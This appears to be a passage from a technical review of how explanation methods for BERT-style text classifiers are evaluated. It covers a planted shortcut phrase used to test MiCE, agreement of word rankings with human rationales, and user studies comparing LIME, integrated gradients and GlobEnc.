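Ross and colleagues planted a rule in the RACE reading questions to see whether MiCE would reveal it. They put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence that contained the correct answer. They could do this only where a sentence shared at least four consecutive words with the correct answer and no wrong answer matched that sentence better, which left 11,188 of the 87,866 training examples. They added the phrase to enough of these to make up 10% of the training data.

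A classifier trained on this data can learn to pick whichever answer is closest to the phrase. It answered 84% of the test questions correctly, the same as the classifier trained on the original data, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy.

In one passage, a father boasts that all four of his children went to a famous university, and the classifier correctly answered "All". MiCE had to edit the passage so that the classifier would answer "Three". It inserted "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks" and left the statement about all of them in place, and the classifier switched to "Three". Across the test, 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase.

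The 17.2% is hard to judge because Ross and colleagues give no figure for the classifier without the bug. The phrase would probably be rare in edits for that classifier if the editor had never seen the altered data. But they don't say whether they trained the editor on that data. If they did, the editor could have learned that the phrase tends to come before the answer named in its instructions, and it might then insert the phrase even when the classifier doesn't respond to it. Running the same editor on both classifiers would show whether it does.

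There is also no measure of how strongly the classifier learned the rule. The ordinary test questions can't provide one, because the phrase was added only to the training data. One could put the phrase in front of a sentence that supports a wrong answer and count how often the classifier chooses that answer. That would give a true rate to compare with the 17.2%.

The experiment shows an advantage of edits over word scores, which cannot point to a phrase missing from the original passage. SHAP or SOC might still find the phrase in the altered training passages, which contain it, but Ross and colleagues didn't try this. The advantage is therefore greatest for someone who has only ordinary texts to explain.

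### Rules that nobody planted

Ross and colleagues had an easier job than a developer would, because the rule was planted and they knew which phrase to count. A developer reading a few hundred edits would have to notice the same odd phrase recurring, and nobody has shown how often people do.

The rule is also simpler than many that a classifier learns on its own, because it is always the same six words in the same place and always points to the right answer. The IMDB classifier's apparent reliance on film ratings, found with MiCE, is less simple, since "4/10", "4" and "10" are separate tokens and the rest of the review matters too. A classifier can also learn several rules that support the same label, like the invented classifier for which either of two words is enough.

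GECO has the same limit. It defines a word as important by its own association with the label, so it does not cover words that matter only in combination. It would therefore be of little use for testing SOC's phrase scores, which are meant for cases such as "not interesting".

Failing to find a planted rule is more informative than finding it, because a method that misses a fixed phrase on which the classifier demonstrably depends is unlikely to find subtler rules, while one that finds the phrase may still miss them. Nobody planted the ratings pattern, so it is better evidence that MiCE is useful in practice, but it remains a hypothesis because there is no known answer to check it against.

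### Agreement with words that people marked

Some datasets come with rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Atanasova and colleagues, whose deletion test favoured gradient norms, also measured how well each method's ranking of words matched these rationales. Their test sets contained 9,824 sentence pairs, 199 film reviews and 2,748 tweets.

They scored each ranking by its average precision. At each word in the ranking that the annotators had marked, they calculated the share of words so far that were marked, then averaged these shares. If annotators marked "dull" and "tedious" in "A dull and tedious film", a ranking that starts with those two words scores 1. A ranking that starts with "dull", "film", "tedious" scores (1 + ⅔) ÷ 2, or 0.83. The table gives the averages for BERT.

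| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient, average | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |

The random scores differ so much because annotators marked about half the words of a tweet but only about 7% of a film review.

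On sentence pairs and tweets, gradient × input with the L2 norm ranked first both in agreement with people and in the deletion test. The two tests gave conflicting results for Shapley sampling on film reviews. Its agreement with people was twice the random level, but masking its top words harmed the classifier less than masking random ones. Its top words may be ones that people find convincing but BERT doesn't need. The conflict could equally come from the deletion test, which worked poorly on these long reviews.

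Atanasova and colleagues repeated the measurement on untrained networks with random weights. For BERT, agreement fell to the random level or below, so its earlier agreement came from training. With the LSTM, plain gradients scored 0.502 on sentence pairs after training and 0.411 without it, against 0.297 for random scores. So more than half of the lead over random scores existed without training. On film reviews the figures were 0.108 and 0.106, so training added almost nothing.

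Perhaps an LSTM responds more to certain positions in a text, and annotators happen to mark words there. Whatever the cause, an explanation can match annotators' choices better than chance even when there are no reasons behind the classifier's predictions.

### When the true reason looks wrong

Agreement with human annotators is most misleading when the classifier is biased. Balkır and colleagues found that "Muslims" alone was enough for one classifier to label "These Muslims disgust me so much" hateful, while "disgust" mattered little. If an annotator marks only "disgust", a faithful explanation that ranks "Muslims" first and "disgust" second has an average precision of 0.5, while an unfaithful one that ranks "disgust" first scores 1. Choosing a method by this measure would therefore favour the one that hides the bias.

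Human rationales are least useful for testing explanations of a classifier's mistakes, which are the predictions that most need explaining. Annotators mark words that support the true label, so Atanasova and colleagues explained each classifier's score for that label, even when the classifier had predicted another. Their measure therefore doesn't test whether an explanation shows why the classifier chose the wrong label.

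In *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, a master's thesis from Barcelona, Ballestero Ribó (2025) found that the two standards conflicted in practice. The thesis applied SHAP, integrated gradients and integrated directional gradients (IDG) to a BERT hate speech classifier trained on HateXplain, whose posts come with marked rationales. IDG extends integrated gradients to groups of words.

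IDG scores only groups that make sense in the structure of the sentence. Its scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a word opposes the label. For two groups $S$ and $T$ with no words in common, the score $v$ must also satisfy

$$v(S \cup T) \geq v(S) + v(T).$$

A phrase can therefore never score less than the sum of its parts, so IDG, unlike SOC, can't show that two words are redundant.

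At the level of single words, IDG agreed best with the annotators but was less faithful than both SHAP and integrated gradients. The thesis measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the faithfulness result has the weaknesses of every deletion test. Even so, the results show that neither agreement with annotators nor measured faithfulness can substitute for the other.

IDG's phrase scores did well on faithfulness, using deletion measures that Ballestero Ribó adapted for phrases. This is encouraging for methods that score phrases, including SOC, but it doesn't show that IDG is more faithful than SHAP or integrated gradients, because those two scored only single words in that comparison.

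### What users prefer and what they can predict

When people rate explanations, their expectations influence the results more directly. In the study by Jin and colleagues, people ranked SOC above GradSHAP by how much it would make them trust the model. Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, collected ratings and also tested whether explanations helped people predict the classifier's output.

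The researchers used a BERT model that detects counter speech (replies that oppose hateful messages) in YouTube comments. It was right 73% of the time. They compared LIME with integrated gradients and GlobEnc, one of the later methods for tracing tokens. They did not report how many people took part.

For the ratings, participants saw five comments with the true and predicted labels. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on whether its explanations were understandable, sufficient, trustworthy, satisfying and helpful.

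| Method | Range of average ratings | Average confidence when predicting |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.7 to 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.7 |
| GlobEnc | 2.0 to 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Text without an explanation | – | 3.6 |

People rated LIME significantly better than GlobEnc on all five questions. Its lead over integrated gradients was narrowly significant on four, with p-values between 0.028 and 0.049. Even LIME's ratings were close to the middle of the scale. Each method appeared in its developers' own visual design, so people may have been rating the display as much as the scores.

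The prediction task avoided that problem by colouring the words the same way for every method. Participants first guessed the classifier's label for five other comments from the text alone, then guessed again with each explanation. Their accuracy was at least 12.9 percentage points higher with an explanation. Integrated gradients helped most, by a further 2.9 points, or about one extra correct answer in 35. That difference is too small to rank the methods on five comments.

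The overall gain is larger but also uncertain. People always guessed without an explanation first, and they saw the same five comments again for every method, so some of the improvement could come from repetition. The classifier had also labelled all five correctly, so an explanation that helped people recognise counter speech would have raised their scores without teaching them anything about the classifier's mistakes.

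People's preferences did not reliably show what helped them. They predicted best with integrated gradients but were least confident with it, and they were most confident with no explanation.

Böck and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing each of the four highest-scoring tokens from 535 YouTube comments and 55 Twitter replies. LIME did best, as it did in the ratings. On the Twitter replies, the median correlation between a token's score and the change in the label's probability was −0.39 for GlobEnc and −0.16 for integrated gradients. Higher scores therefore went with larger falls in probability more clearly for GlobEnc, but users preferred integrated gradients on four of the five questions.

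Prediction is the most relevant of these tasks for someone who has to decide when to rely on a classifier. In principle, researchers could also use it to compare MiCE's edits with SHAP's or SOC's word scores, but they would have to change the design. In a task with two labels, showing an edit with its new label reveals the original prediction, even if the edit doesn't help explain it. The CAT study had a milder form of this problem, since its participants could rule out one label.

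A fairer test would show people explanations of some texts and then ask them to predict the classifier's labels for new ones. A third group would see the same texts and labels without explanations, to separate the benefit of explanations from the benefit of practice. The new texts should include some that the classifier gets wrong, because knowing the correct label doesn't help people predict the classifier's label for those.
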